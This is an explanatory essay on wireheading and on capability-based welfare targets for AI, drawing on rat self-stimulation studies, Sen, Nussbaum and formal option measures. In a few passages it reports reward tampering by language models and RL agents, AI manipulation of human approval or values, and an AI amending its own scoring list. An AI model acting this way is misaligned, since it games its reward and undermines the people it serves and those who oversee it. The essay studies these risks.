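# Options, capabilities and human empowerment as welfare targets for AI

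## Wireheading, and why one might measure welfare by what people can do

Wireheading means producing pleasant feelings directly in a person's brain, without the life that normally goes with them. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which psychologists ran a wire into a rat's brain and let the rat switch on the current. AI researchers use it to describe one way a well-meant instruction could end badly. A powerful AI system told to make people happy might do so more quickly and reliably with electrodes than by helping them get good work, friends or health. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers think the trouble starts with choosing happiness as the target. They would instead measure welfare by what people are able to do and be, and let people choose among those options themselves.

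### The rats

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, his later account for general readers, describes a white rat in an enclosure about three feet square, with a probe in or near its hypothalamus, a deep brain region involved in hunger and other drives. Each time the rat entered one corner, Olds pressed a hand switch to send a brief pulse of current through the probe. The rat left briefly after the first pulse, returned sooner after the second, and stayed after the third. Before long, Olds could guide it to any corner an observer picked by pressing the switch whenever it stepped in the right direction.

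Olds then worked with Peter Milner, who was teaching him the technique, and they let the animal control the switch. They used a Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever that delivers a reward, and made a pulse of current the only reward. Olds and Milner (1954) published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats kept pressing for current to the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, at rates comparable to those for natural rewards, and the two men inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

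*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a review published four years later, gives the pressing rates. The pedal sat under the box's only opening, so even without current a rat looking out stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, then five times an hour or fewer. With current, rats pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour, and the rate reached 7,000 an hour with electrodes in one part of the midbrain. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. Rats would also cross a grid that painfully shocked their feet to reach the next pedal, and they put up with far more pain for stimulation than hungry rats did for food. In his popular account, Olds describes a test in which rats with 45 minutes a day to eat gave up food almost entirely once a stimulation pedal stood beside the food pedal, and would have starved if the experimenter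 had not stepped in.

Popular versions of this story tend to leave out two cautions. First, the insatiable rat had its electrode in the hypothalamus. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, the region named in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24. Second, a rat that presses 7,000 times an hour is certainly working for the current, but it may not enjoy it. Most neuroscientists of the 1980s would have seen no difference between the two. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review of later research, describes how studies of food reward in rats led researchers to distinguish "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, and how studies in people have since confirmed the distinction. An AI that judged pleasure by how hard people work for something could therefore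 produce widespread craving and very little joy. Most philosophical discussion supposes that the optimiser does produce real pleasure.

### Tampering with a reward and tampering with a person

The rat that pressed the lever also got the reward. When an AI serves people, the AI acts but the people get the reward, so writers on AI have used "wireheading" for two different failures.

One happens inside the machine. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase its reward, a number computed by a program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how such a system may have an incentive to tamper with that program or its output, and gives the rat experiments as a real-world case. There are now laboratory examples. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two small language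 models grade their own answers and used the grade as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's grades rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05; with an outside measure as the reward, quality reached about 0.20. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simple agents a reward for relieving artificial needs, along with a button that reset the needs to zero. In one puzzle, agents with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The learning process got stuck on using the button, even though the button could never earn an agent more than 0.75 per attempt and some way of solving the puzzle earned more on every layout that Metoyer checked.

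These agents ruined their own training without affecting anyone's brain. In the other kind of failure, which bears on human welfare, an AI produces the feelings in the people it serves. "Wireheading" without qualification means this second kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the worry well known in *Superintelligence* (2014), which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, summarises on its website. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles in a permanent grin. If it were forbidden to touch the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI with the goal of making people happy might implant electrodes that continuously stimulate their pleasure centres.

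Bostrom argues that a clever machine might know perfectly well that nobody meant this. Its goal would still be the one in its code, and knowing what the programmers meant would not change that goal. Richard Loosemore, as the summary mentions, has criticised this sort of argument for assuming a style of AI design that developers need not follow. The criticism is fair when the argument assumes a literal-minded program. It applies less to a system that learns from a score, because the score determines which behaviour the training strengthens, whatever the system may have learned about the ordinary meaning of "happy".

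These two failures combine when an AI's reward comes from human approval. The person who approves is then part of the reward process, and the easiest way to a higher reward may be to manipulate her. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes this as an incentive to "hack" the human. It also makes the stronger claim that even an AI whose reward matched a person's true interests could, through its recommendations alone, change what she prefers and weaken her control over her later choices, without stimulating her brain directly. This argument is theoretical, though, and the laboratory results above concern agents that tampered with their own reward.

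### Three accounts of welfare

To say what has gone wrong for a person with electrodes in her pleasure centres, we need an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort these accounts into three families. According to the pleasure account, or hedonism, all that counts is how good or bad a life feels from the inside. According to the preference account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Defenders of objective goods hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or desire them.

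An optimiser that aims at pleasure can produce it by altering the brain directly. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, draw on research according to which a sensation is pleasant only when activity in certain "hedonic hotspots" in the brain adds what the researchers call a pleasure gloss. With good enough drugs or surgery, a machine could add the maximum gloss to everything people sense. It could also rebuild their brains so that a single experience gets all the gloss, and choose one that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground.

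The preference account is still open to wireheading, even though hardly anyone wants to lie on the ground for ever, because wants are also in the brain and an optimiser that aims to satisfy them can change them. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers's description of this danger, an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values", and give two reasons why changing people's wishes might be easier than granting them. A single person's preferences often contradict one another, so no possible world satisfies them all, and one person's success is often another's defeat. Both obstacles disappear if the machine makes everybody want only a pleasure that it can easily provide.

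Neither argument is a refutation. A determined hedonist can accept the electrodes, though Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a thought experiment about a life of simulated experiences, persuaded many philosophers that something other than feeling matters. A preference theorist can say that only the wants a person had before the machine interfered should count. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend "ideal preference" theories, a more demanding kind of preference theory. But education, love and age also change what people want, and nobody would protect a person from all of these. So the preference theorist needs a test that separates good changes from bad ones, and that test cannot come from the wants themselves.

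Measures of welfare based on objective goods are less vulnerable to wireheading. Electrically stimulating someone's brain may make them feel as if they have a friend, but it doesn't give them one. However, somebody has to decide which goods count, and an AI that increased all of them could push people into healthy, sociable and well-informed lives that they never asked for.

### What people can do and be

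The proposal to look at what people can do comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who first set it out in lectures in 1979. His central notion is the functioning, which is something a person does or is, such as eating well, having shelter or taking part in the life of her town. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not she takes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* uses a bicycle to show how capabilities differ from possessions. A bicycle gives most people a way to get around, but a person without legs who has one still lacks transport, even if the bicycle happens to delight her.

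Sen's best-known example of why unused opportunities count is the contrast between fasting and starving. Two people may be equally short of food and in the same physical state, but one of them could eat and has decided not to. Any account that looks only at results will miss this difference. Sen still counted happiness as one functioning among many, but he refused to treat it as the only evidence of welfare. This was partly because people in bad circumstances come to want no more than they can get, which philosophers call adaptive preference.

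An AI system could aim to protect or widen what people can do and be, and let them decide how to use those capabilities. It would not need a theory of each person's good. Someone who cares most about pleasure could pursue it, and someone who cares more about God, mathematics or her children than about her own comfort could pursue those. Sen proposed capability as the right thing to look at when judging how people are faring. Making it a quantity for an AI to increase is a separate decision that goes beyond his proposal.

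A machine also needs a welfare measure it can compute, so many of the formal proposals replace capabilities with options. An option is an outcome that a person could bring about by some action open to her, whether or not it is worth having. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the chance to buy a tenth brand of washing powder matters far less than the chance to vote, and Sen never meant capability to be a count. But options are easy to count, usually in bits. One bit is the amount of choice in a decision between two outcomes, when each is certain to follow if the person picks it. In general, a sure choice among *k* outcomes amounts to log₂ *k* bits, so four outcomes give 2 bits, eight give 3, and each doubling adds one.

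Life is seldom so reliable, and for that reason the formal work relies on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells about another. The two things here are a person's action and the state of the world afterwards. Write *H*(*A*) for an observer's uncertainty about which action she took, and *H*(*A* | *S*) for the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the later state *S*. The mutual information is the difference:

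*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*)

If the observer can identify her action with certainty from the later state, no uncertainty remains to subtract, and the mutual information equals the observer's initial uncertainty about the action. If the world takes the same course whatever she does, the observer learns nothing about her action from the state, and the mutual information is zero.

### Mara and the bliss device

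Suppose Mara has eight actions open to her on a given day, and each leads with certainty to a different outcome, such as a day at work, a visit to her sister or an afternoon in the library. A choice among eight options is worth 3 bits. If she takes each action equally often, the mutual information between her action and its outcome is also 3 bits, because anyone who sees the outcome can tell which action she took. If her actions become unreliable, so that each leads with equal chance to its own outcome or to the next one on the list (the last wrapping round to the first), an observer can only narrow her action down to two, and the mutual information drops to 2 bits. It also depends on her habits. If all eight actions work perfectly but she only ever takes two of them, equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit, although the other six actions remain open to her.

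Now an AI offers or imposes a bliss device, a machine that gives real, intense and lasting pleasure with no hangover or hidden pain. The device has three versions.

In the locked version, all eight of Mara's actions leave her in bliss. She can still move about and try things, but she can't get out.

In the unlocked version, one action keeps her in bliss and the other seven lead out to seven different outcomes, as reliably as before. But the device has removed her wish to leave, so she stays, and if asked, she truthfully says that she is where she wants to be. An AI that scored itself by her pleasure, or by how well her situation matches her present wishes, would have nothing left to improve.

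In the version that is permanent by choice, the AI leaves Mara's brain and wishes alone. Her eight actions work as they did before, and the device is a ninth option. She knows that if she takes it, the bliss will last for the rest of her life and she will never make another choice.

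## Sen's case against measuring welfare by happiness

The pleasure in all three versions of Mara's bliss device is real, so anyone who objects to the device has to explain why real pleasure might not be enough. Sen was writing about poverty, disability and inequality, not such machines, and much of his case against happiness as a measure concerns people who say they are well when they are ill or underfed. Only some of his arguments still apply when the good feeling is real.

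### A cheerful man who cannot walk

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) considers how to divide a fixed sum of money between a disabled man and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Utilitarians want to maximise total utility, by which they mean pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, so they would give the wizard more. The disabled man would then have less money, as well as getting less utility from each pound. Someone who wanted to equalise people's total utility would give him extra money to make up for his lower total.

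Sen then changes the example so that the man has a sunny temperament, or expects little from life, or believes he will get his reward in the next one, and his total utility is as high as anybody's. Now someone who wants to equalise utility has no reason to help him either. Nor does the philosopher John Rawls, who judged people's advantages by their share of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, because the man has the same goods as everyone else. But the man still can't get about, and if that gives him a claim to help, Sen argues, the claim must rest on what he is able to do. Sen introduces the idea of a basic capability to describe this.

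Sen argues against welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how much utility each person has in it. He calls welfarism "an extremist position" because it excludes all other information. Someone can agree that happiness matters and still reject welfarism by also giving some weight to whether a person is hungry, cold or oppressed.

Sen developed the point in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) and later in *Development as Freedom* (1999), his fullest statement of the approach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of neglect that he finds in welfarism. "Physical condition neglect" means considering a person's body only through her feelings about it, so welfarism does not count an untreated illness she has got used to. "Valuational neglect" means ignoring her considered judgement of her life, which is also distinct from her feelings.

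Measuring welfare by happiness can also lead to valuational neglect, which means ignoring a person's own evaluation of her life. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, points out that a person can learn to be happy without something she still values. Her happiness is genuine, but her life lacks something by her own standards. Utilitarians often reply that looking beyond a person's utility is paternalistic. Sen answers that a person's utility is different from her evaluation of her life, and that only overriding that evaluation is paternalistic.

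### Fasting and starving

The cheerful man lacks a functioning that his neighbours have, since they can walk around town and he can't. In Sen's comparison of fasting with starving, both people have the same functioning, being undernourished, but only the one who fasts has the capability to be well nourished.

Suppose a woman can choose among four ways of life, A, B, C and D, and picks A. Then B, C and D become unavailable, and she goes on living exactly as she would have done. Sen says only that it is "not absurd" to think her standard of living has fallen somewhat, and he thinks the life a person actually leads deserves most of the attention. He also suggests describing the loss by counting the choosing as part of the functioning. Living in way A when B is also available is then a different "refined" functioning from living in way A with no alternative. Similarly, a starving person without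 food cannot fast, because fasting means choosing not to eat when one could.

This gives Sen an objection to the locked bliss device that a hedonist doesn't have. Mara, in the locked device, feels exactly the same bliss as a woman who could leave at any time but has thought about it and chosen to stay. A hedonist must rate their lives equally, while Sen can say that Mara has lost the freedom to leave. The comparison helps less with the unlocked device, which removes only her wish to leave. To object to that device, Sen would have to say something about where people's wishes come from.

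### Learning not to want

Sen argues that people living in poverty or subordination often lose the courage to want things that luckier people want without hesitation. His examples include slaves, the unemployed, the destitute and "the tamed housewife". When such a person gets the little she asks for, it would be a mistake to count this as a great success. She may not ask for more because she has no hope of getting it and fears disappointment. She may still value having more, and might say so if she could reflect without fear.

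Jon Elster, a political theorist, gave the best-known account of how such wishes arise. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. According to Elster, wanting what one cannot have is uncomfortable, and people may relieve the discomfort by unconsciously downgrading the thing out of reach. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains herself to want less. The fox and the Stoic may end up equally content, but the fox's preference is suspect because of how it formed.

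Elster and Sen therefore object to slightly different things. Elster objects to the process that shaped a person's wishes, which could affect a rich person as easily as a poor one. Sen objects mainly to the deprivation that contentment hides, whatever process produced it. The bliss device is the reverse of the usual case, because Mara's wishes shrink while her options stay as wide as before. Elster's objection seems to fit her case better than Sen's, since the device changed her wishes without her taking any part in it.

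### The widows near Calcutta

Sen's evidence for adaptation includes a survey from 1944, the year after a famine killed huge numbers of people in Bengal. *The Capabilities Approach* (2017), a Pomona College course page, quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of it, which draws on an essay Sen published in 1984. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta and asked people, including many widows and widowers, to rate their own health. By Nussbaum's account, 45.6 per cent of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although widows in India tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

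A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the argument compares these widows' answers with what was generally true of widows, not with a doctor's examination of the same women. The figures also don't show why the widows answered as they did. Some may have adapted in Sen's sense, either not noticing that they were ill or thinking of their symptoms as normal for a widow. Others may have known they were ill but thought it improper to complain to a stranger, which would not be adaptation in his sense.

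Sen later made a similar argument about whole states. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) discusses a short 2002 article in which he observed that, among Indian states, people reported the most illness in Kerala, where literacy was highest and lives were long, and the least in Bihar, where lives were short and medical care was poor. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans when compared disease by disease. Sen's explanation was that education and access to doctors help people recognise their illnesses.

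Poorer and less educated Indians mostly report more illness than better-off Indians, though one might expect the reverse if this explanation held for individuals too. Srinivasan and colleagues found this in a national survey from 2014. They also describe an earlier study by Subramanian and colleagues (2009), in which people with no formal education were about two and a half times as likely as those with education beyond secondary school to say that they had been sick in the previous 15 days. In a study of Kerala alone, however, people in the highest-spending group were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than people in the lowest.

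These results limit Sen's argument without refuting it. A poor man in Bihar may report more illness than his richer neighbour but still much less than he would if he had grown up in Kerala. Researchers would have to both question and examine people to find out how much illness goes unreported, and according to Srinivasan and colleagues, nobody has yet established a reliable link between the two kinds of assessment. On present evidence, self-reports reflect some deprivation within a country but may be badly misleading when researchers compare groups with different expectations.

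### Two claims about contentment

Discussions of adaptive preference often conflate two conclusions that can be drawn from these examples. The measurement claim is that a person's report that she is content is poor evidence of how well she is faring. The value claim is that her happiness may be real and still not be all that matters. The widows support the measurement claim. The cheerful man is meant to support the value claim, because Sen stipulates that his utility is as high as other people's.

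A hedonist can accept the measurement claim. If downtrodden people feel wretched but tell interviewers that they are fine, the questionnaire is faulty and researchers need a better way to find out how people feel. Besides, the interviewers in 1944 asked the widows about their health, and a woman who misjudges her health can still be right about her happiness. In *Beyond the grumpy rich man and the happy peasant*, White reaches a compatible conclusion from research on food policy in rural India. She finds that people's perceptions contribute most when researchers take them on their own terms rather than as a stand-in for objective outcomes.

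Research on adaptation also suggests that happiness surveys reflect people's circumstances more than Sen's examples imply. The psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years, and reported in 2004 that people who lost their jobs recovered some of their life satisfaction, but on average not all of it, even after they found work again. In 2007 Lucas reported that people who became disabled were markedly less satisfied afterward and adapted little in the following years. But the people in these studies could remember something better. Sen was mostly concerned with people who had never had it, and they may have adapted much more completely.

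This dispute hardly matters for judging wireheading, though. Suppose engineers gave an AI a perfect pleasure meter, one that stayed accurate even when people put on a brave face or had low expectations. The measurement claim would no longer be a reason against making happiness the target, and the AI could use the meter to check that its electrodes worked. Mara really does feel as good as she says she does, so only the value claim can be an objection to her device.

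### How much of the case reaches the device

Sen argues for the value claim most directly with the example of a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. He asks whether we can possibly believe that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. Most people will say no, but perhaps for reasons that do not apply to Mara. They may doubt that a sick and exhausted man is very happy. They may think rest and medicine would make him happier still, in which case a hedonist would want to help him too. Or they may be angry with whoever profits from his work.

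Most of these reasons don't apply to the bliss device. We stipulated that Mara's pleasure is intense, she could be in perfect health, and no one needs to be exploiting her. That leaves Sen's principle that the standard of a person's life cannot be detached from the nature of that life. Many people find this principle convincing, but hedonists deny it, and the example of the exploited worker should not change their minds.

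The argument about the cheerful man has a similar gap. If we share Sen's reaction, it shows that the man has a claim to help. But Sen notes that some claims do not depend on wellbeing. For example, a woman who does the same job as men should get the same pay, even if she is no worse off than they are. Someone might likewise explain the cheerful man's claim as a matter of fairness and still believe that his life is going as well as anyone's.

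In the same lecture, Sen also objects that welfarism weighs pleasures by their intensity alone, whatever their source. He takes from Rawls the example of people who enjoy seeing others have less liberty, and points out that anyone who counts this pleasure for less than an equally intense pleasure in food or work has given up welfarism. Once sources matter, a pleasure from an electrode might count for less than the same pleasure from a friendship. But the pleasure in Rawls's example is objectionable because it involves others' loss of liberty. The bliss device need not harm anyone else, so its critic needs another reason to discount the pleasure it gives.

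Valuational neglect gives Sen his strongest argument here because it relies on Mara's own judgement rather than a philosopher's. If the unlocked device has removed her wish to leave but not her opinion that her work and her sister matter, she is happy without things she still values, and Sen can say that the device has made her life worse by her own standards. A more thorough device would change that opinion too, so that Mara would sincerely approve of her life and the argument would no longer apply. Sen also allows evaluation by a society's shared standards, but he says that the choice between these and the person's own standards depends on the purpose of the comparison. An AI that could change Mara's opinions might also be able to change everyone else's.

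### How much pleasure should count

Even if we accept the value claim, it does not follow that the device is bad for Mara, since happiness still counts for something. To compare whole lives, Sen starts with a rule he calls dominance, by which one life ranks above another if it contains more of some valued thing and no less of any other. This rule cannot rank Mara's life with the device against her life without it, because she gains pleasure and loses other things. To rank them, we need to give each valued thing a weight. Sen thinks that people may be able to agree on a range for each weight even when they cannot agree on an exact figure, and that we can leave some comparisons undecided.

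A made-up example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that Mara's life without the device scores 4 for pleasure and 6 for everything else of value, and that life in the device scores 10 for pleasure and 1 for everything else. If pleasure has weight *w* and the rest has weight 1 − *w*, the device makes her better off when

10*w* + 1(1 − *w*) > 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*),

that is, when *w* is more than 5/11, or about 0.45. If people agreed that the right weight was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, they would all reject the device. But now suppose that a better machine raises the pleasure score to 104. The same calculation favours the device whenever *w* is more than 1/21, which is just under 0.05, and the same people would all have to accept it.

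With such fixed weights, any positive weight on pleasure justifies wireheading if the machine can produce enough pleasure. A capability theorist could avoid this result by capping how much pleasure can add to the total, or by requiring a minimum of the other things that no amount of pleasure can replace. Sen's approach allows either option but does not require one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he declined to list the things that make a life good because he thought the people concerned should settle this through public discussion and democratic decision.

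## Nussbaum's list of central capabilities as a target for AI

Martha Nussbaum requires the kind of minimum that Sen left optional. In her version of the capability approach, a just society gives every person enough of ten "central capabilities", and no amount of pleasure can make up for too little of any of them. She defended the list in *Women and Human Development* (2000). This is a shortened form of the version that Nussbaum (2011) gives in *Creating Capabilities*:

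1. Life: being able to have a life of normal length, without an early death.
2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to think and create, with an adequate education and free speech, and to have pleasant experiences and avoid useless pain.
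5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve, long for things, and feel gratitude and justified anger.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a view of what is good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with other people and care about them, and to have their respect.
8. Other species: being able to live in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation.
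10. Control over one's environment: being able to take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum sets an ample threshold for each capability, which every person should be able to reach. A government cannot make up for a shortfall in one capability by supplying a great deal of another, or by handing out money. People who lack religious freedom have a claim against their government even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure. A gain for some people also cannot excuse a shortfall for others. Nussbaum criticises countries that support the family as a single unit without looking at what each member can do.

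In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) argues that governments should secure these capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. She gives the example of the American Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but support the right to vote. Compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. She makes a few exceptions. The law may require children to go to school, because they will need what they learn there as adults. A government must also treat people with respect whether or not they ask for it, so it would be wrong to give each citizen a penny and then humiliate anyone who doesn't spend it on respectful treatment. She would also prohibit slavery even when someone agrees to it by contract.

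### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum distinguishes between a person's own abilities and what her surroundings let her do. Basic capabilities (a term Sen uses differently) are the innate faculties that make later training possible, such as a newborn's potential for language. Internal capabilities are the skills, health and confidence that a person develops from them. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the social, political and economic conditions that let her use it. People who have learned to argue about politics but live under censorship have the internal capability without the combined one. The thresholds apply to combined capabilities.

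In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns accepts these distinctions but dislikes the names. She would call an internal capability a skill, talent or character trait, because it is not a real opportunity to do anything.

An AI could block Mara's opportunities to use her skills, or it could let her skills decay even though the opportunities remain. Nussbaum notes that people can lose an internal capability when they have no opportunity to use it. An assistant that did all of Mara's planning and writing for her might have this effect without forbidding her anything.

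### The list and the locked bliss device

An AI that ran the locked bliss device well could satisfy the first two items on the list by keeping Mara fed, sheltered and healthy for a life of normal length. It would also give her pleasant experiences and spare her pain, which Nussbaum includes under senses, imagination and thought, and Mara would probably laugh a good deal, which is part of play. Some other items depend on details such as whether she has a garden or a pet inside the device. She would be safe from assault but unable to go where she liked, so she would fall short on bodily integrity.

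The device clearly violates four items. Mara could think about how to live, but all eight of her actions lead to bliss, so her conclusions would make no difference to her life, which defeats the purpose of practical reason. She might feel loved, but she would lack affiliation because she could not visit or help her sister. She would have no control over her environment because she could not take a job or join a political campaign. Finally, Nussbaum thinks people should be able to feel grief, longing and justified anger, which uninterrupted bliss would prevent.

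As each threshold applies separately, one clear failure is enough to condemn the device, however much pleasure it produces.

A hedonist may ask why anyone should accept the list. Nussbaum appeals to human dignity, which she admits is vague, and argues that respecting it leads to different policies than aiming for satisfaction. Her example is the education of people with severe cognitive disabilities. Many of them could probably be satisfied without much schooling, but the court cases that opened public schools to them relied on dignity at crucial points. If we think schools owe a contented child with Down syndrome an education, we seem to accept that contentment is not enough. A hedonist could reply that education usually makes people happier in the long run, but this reply would not help Mara, whose happiness is already as great as the machine can make it.

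The list is less clear about the other two versions. The unlocked device violates it only if losing the wish to leave damages an internal capability such as practical reason. Nussbaum (2014) suggests that having capabilities encourages people to hope for more and prevents pessimistic adaptive preferences, but Mara loses her wish to leave while her opportunities stay in place. As for choosing permanent bliss, Nussbaum thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether to allow acts that destroy a person's own capabilities, such as taking hard drugs.

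### Giving the list to an AI

Nussbaum wrote the list for constitutions and governments. A designer who gave it to an AI would have to add several things, the first being instructions for when the AI cannot meet the threshold for every capability. Nussbaum describes poor parents in the Indian state of Gujarat who feel they must keep their children out of school because the family needs their wages to survive. She calls such choices tragic because every option wrongs the child. She wants governments to change the conditions that force people to make these choices.

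An AI would still have to act before every threshold can be met. Suppose the thresholds for health and education are both 10. One plan would bring a child to 10 for health and 2 for education, and another would bring her to 7 for each. The first plan meets one threshold and the second meets none, but the second leaves a smaller total shortfall (6 instead of 8). Nussbaum accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities, but she gives no formula for setting them. Any formula a designer supplied would trade one capability against another.

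The list also gives an AI nothing more to do once everyone is above every threshold. Nussbaum intends it as a partial account of justice that people with different religions and philosophies can share, and she leaves the rest to ordinary politics. This limit is useful in an AI, because a system with no further target has no reason to look for extreme ways of increasing anything. But if designers told the AI to maximise pleasure once it had met the thresholds, it would again have a reason to wirehead people. Because the thresholds concern what people are able to do, the AI might try to get everyone into pleasure devices that they were free to leave. Nussbaum says that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people slept all their lives, but she sets no minimum for how much people must use them.

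Several items also assume that human life stays roughly as it is. If medicine allowed people to live to 200, it would be unclear whether an AI should aim for the old "normal length" or the new one. If machines did nearly all paid work, people could still have the right to seek employment "on an equal basis with others", since none of them would have any chance of a job. Nussbaum does not derive the list from a theory of human nature, so she can revise it when circumstances change. More general wording would also make the list easier to apply to new circumstances. Robeyns gives Adam Smith's example of being able to appear in public without shame, which required a linen shirt in his day and requires other clothes elsewhere. A capability described this generally still applies when customs change, but an AI would have to do more to interpret it.

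### Who decides what is on the list

Sen's preference for public discussion is only one of his reasons for not fixing a list like Nussbaum's. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns explains that Sen thinks different purposes need different lists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, he also argues that no list is complete, because people should always be able to revise it.

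Nussbaum replies that a government cannot simply promote freedom, because freedoms conflict. A company's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen said that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly, just as men can use their strength to beat up women. Nussbaum objected that some freedoms, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty, are unjust by definition.

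She also denies that we can tell which freedoms matter by asking what people would pay for them. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but she thinks justice requires the right to vote and not the freedom to ride without a helmet. If each country could decide what belongs on the list, one might decide that girls do not need an education.

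In practice they disagree less than this suggests. Nussbaum expects to revise the list, words it abstractly, and wants each country's citizens, legislature and courts to work out the details. But she thinks good arguments should settle what belongs on it, regardless of how many people support them. Robeyns points out that the capability approach needs no list, but each particular use of it needs a selection suited to its purpose. In earlier work on gender inequality, she proposed a procedure for making that selection. Under it, researchers would state their list openly and defend it, justify the method they used to draw it up, and leave out nothing important. They would also write an ideal list before cutting it down to fit the available data.

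Anyone who sets a target for an AI has a particular use in mind, so they need to select some capabilities. Sen's concern about who makes the selection is more pressing here, because one company's list could affect people in many countries. Nussbaum's reliance on good arguments also gives limited protection if the AI argues better than the people judging its arguments. An AI scored on the list should at least have no power to amend it, since lowering a threshold may be easier than meeting it.

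A recent proposal to align AI with human goods is closer to Sen's position. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They mention some values that recur across many cultures, including bodily safety, relationships, agency and participation in a moral community. These overlap with Nussbaum's list, but the researchers say even these recurring values lack universal support, and they reject any single conception of a good life. They want users and communities to choose what a system should help them with, and many institutions to share oversight. They leave open who has the standing to define flourishing when these groups disagree.

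Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, tried letting the public choose an AI's principles. They recruited about 1,000 people, chosen to be demographically representative, to draft principles for a language model. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias than a comparison model and did equally well on standard tests. This suggests that developers can use a publicly written list without making a model perform worse, but it does not show whether the model expanded its users' capabilities.

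### Measuring capabilities with questionnaires

An AI can aim at a threshold only if it can find out how far people are from it. Health economists usually measure capabilities by asking people about them. The ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults, covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each, people choose one of four statements about how much of it they can have. Researchers convert the answers into a score between 0 and 1, using weights based on the views of the British public. The OCAP-18 follows Nussbaum's list more closely. Its 18 questions include whether people feel safe walking near their home, whether they are free to express their views, and how often they lose sleep over worry.

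ICECAP-A combines the answers to its five questions into a single score, so more enjoyment can compensate for less autonomy. Nussbaum rules out such trade-offs, and an AI that had to respect her thresholds would need to keep the five answers separate.

Both questionnaires also depend on what people say about themselves, so the doubts about the widows near Calcutta apply here too. People who have never tried something may also not know whether they could do it. A woman who has never looked for paid work may wrongly believe that she could find some. Researchers can instead look at what people do, as Nussbaum does when she treats high turnout in Gujarat as evidence that people there are able to vote. But this method misses people who could vote and choose not to.

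In the locked device, Mara would truthfully choose the highest statement for enjoyment. She might also feel so secure and loved that she would choose the highest statements for stability and attachment. If an AI's reward depended on her answers, the AI could increase its reward by changing her mood or beliefs. Designers would need evidence that does not depend on what she feels or believes, such as whether the door opens when she pushes it.

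### London and Heidari's account of benefit

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to define when an AI system benefits someone. They start with a person's resources *x*, her own characteristics *c* and the conditions *s* of her society. A particular way of using her resources, *f*, gives her a set of functionings:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

For example, an older woman can read library books if she knows how to read, can get to a library, and lives in a society that has libraries and lets her use them. Let *Q* be all the sets of functionings she could achieve by choosing different resources and ways of using them. A function *r* rates each one on the ten central capabilities, and *θ* gives the minimum rating for each capability. The lives open to her that meet every minimum, which London and Heidari call her real freedom, are then

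*D* = {*b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ* for all ten capabilities}.

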